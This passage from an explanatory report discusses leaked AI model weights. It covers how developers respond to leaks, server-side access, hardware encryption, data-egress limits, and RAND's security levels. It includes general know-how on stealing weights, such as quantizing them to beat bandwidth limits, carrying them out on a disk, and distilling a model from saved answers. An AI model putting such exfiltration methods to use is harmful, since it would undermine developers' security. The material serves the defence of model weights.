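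A developer could send Pirate Face a takedown notice, since it links to the files. The notice might get the entry removed, but it wouldn't affect anyone who already had the magnet link.

### Responses outside the courts

Saying nothing, as Anthropic seems to have done about Numbat, is the easiest response and avoids confirming that a file is real. If the file is fake, a denial would end the argument, but silence about the next file might then look like an admission. Silence makes less sense when the file is genuine and the developer wants to keep its trade-secret rights. The DVD association's position, for example, weakened with every week that DeCSS spread.

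A developer can reasonably ask for credit, as Mistral did, when the leaked model is old. Doing so would be unwise if the leaked model were the developer's best current one, because the request confirms where the files came from and encourages people to think that the company doesn't mind the leak.

Officially releasing a better model can make a leak less attractive than any takedown notice could, as SDXL 1.0 did with the leaked version 0.9. But the developer has to be willing to give the weights away. If it offers the better model only as a paid service, people who want a free or private copy will still prefer the leak.

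A developer that doesn't want to comment on a particular file can still warn people that it has released no weights for the model and that supposed copies may contain malware. The fake OpenAI repository of May 2026 shows why people might need this warning. Publishing the hash of the genuine file would help them more, but it would also let anyone confirm a real leak.

Legal action against the recipient is the most promising option for a developer that wants compensation. The recipient accepted the developer's terms, and a corporate customer can probably pay. But the developer must prove who leaked the file, and a signed download link or a watermark identifies only the recipient's account or copy, which an intruder might have accessed. Suing a customer may also frighten off other customers. No developer in these cases has publicly sued a recipient.

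### Keeping the weights on the developer's servers

A developer can avoid most of these difficulties by keeping the weights on its own servers, where partners can send text, receive answers and even fine-tune the model. If Mistral had done this with Miqu, the customer's employee would have had no weights to upload. The senators who wrote to Meta in 2023 asked about the same arrangement for researchers. But some customers won't send confidential documents to another company, and researchers who want to modify a model's internal calculations need much more access than a chat window provides.

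Remote access to a model can also leak, though with less lasting damage. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 outsiders used access Anthropic had given a contractor to reach Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release. Anthropic could cut off that access, but intruders can save a model's answers and use them to train an imitation.

If a customer insists on running the model itself, the developer can encrypt the weights and release the key only to approved hardware. Nvidia's data-centre chips since the H100 can protect data from the machine's operator while processing it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that hardware protection could greatly reduce the number of ways to steal weights and help countries check one another's promises about where a model runs. These are goals for further work, and flaws in the hardware or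 its software could still expose the key.

*CloakLM* (2026) describes a software defence for models that run on rented machines. It disguises how the weights are laid out in the graphics processor's memory, so someone who copies the memory can't easily reconstruct the model. The paper focuses on deployed models because they run in many data centres and stay unchanged across millions of requests, which gives an attacker more places to look and more time.

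Developers can also limit how much data leaves the servers that hold the weights. Text is small compared with a model. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each come to about 4 GB, so a service of that size could work with a limit of 10 GB a day. A thief would then need this long to send out a model, even if nobody else used the connection:

| Model | Size | Days at 10 GB a day |
|---|---:|---:|
| Miqu, about 5 bits per weight | 41.4 GB | 4 |
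| Miqu, 16 bits per weight | 138 GB | 14 |
| Numbat, as claimed | 7,720 GB | 772 |

Anthropic announced limits on outgoing data in May 2025, reasoning that the size of its models would make them slow to steal over the network. Such limits protect large models much better than small ones. A thief can shorten the transfer by quantizing the weights first, or avoid the limits by carrying the weights out on a disk.

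### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* identified 38 ways to attack a developer, as Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a co-author's security company, explains. It also proposed five levels of security:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
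| SL4 | Most operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

Developers don't publish enough detail for outsiders to check which security level they have reached. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps working on parts of SL4. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public commitment. It adds that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

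Even SL5 would not have prevented the LLaMA or Miqu leaks if the developers had still sent the files to outsiders. The security levels matter more when a company keeps a model to itself, because someone would then have to steal it.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) extends the approach to the know-how behind models, listing 44 ways to obtain it and proposing five levels of protection. A company can keep its weights on a few secured servers, but its employees know its training methods and can reveal some of them in a short conversation. The lower levels of protection consist largely of precautions that most leading developers may already take.
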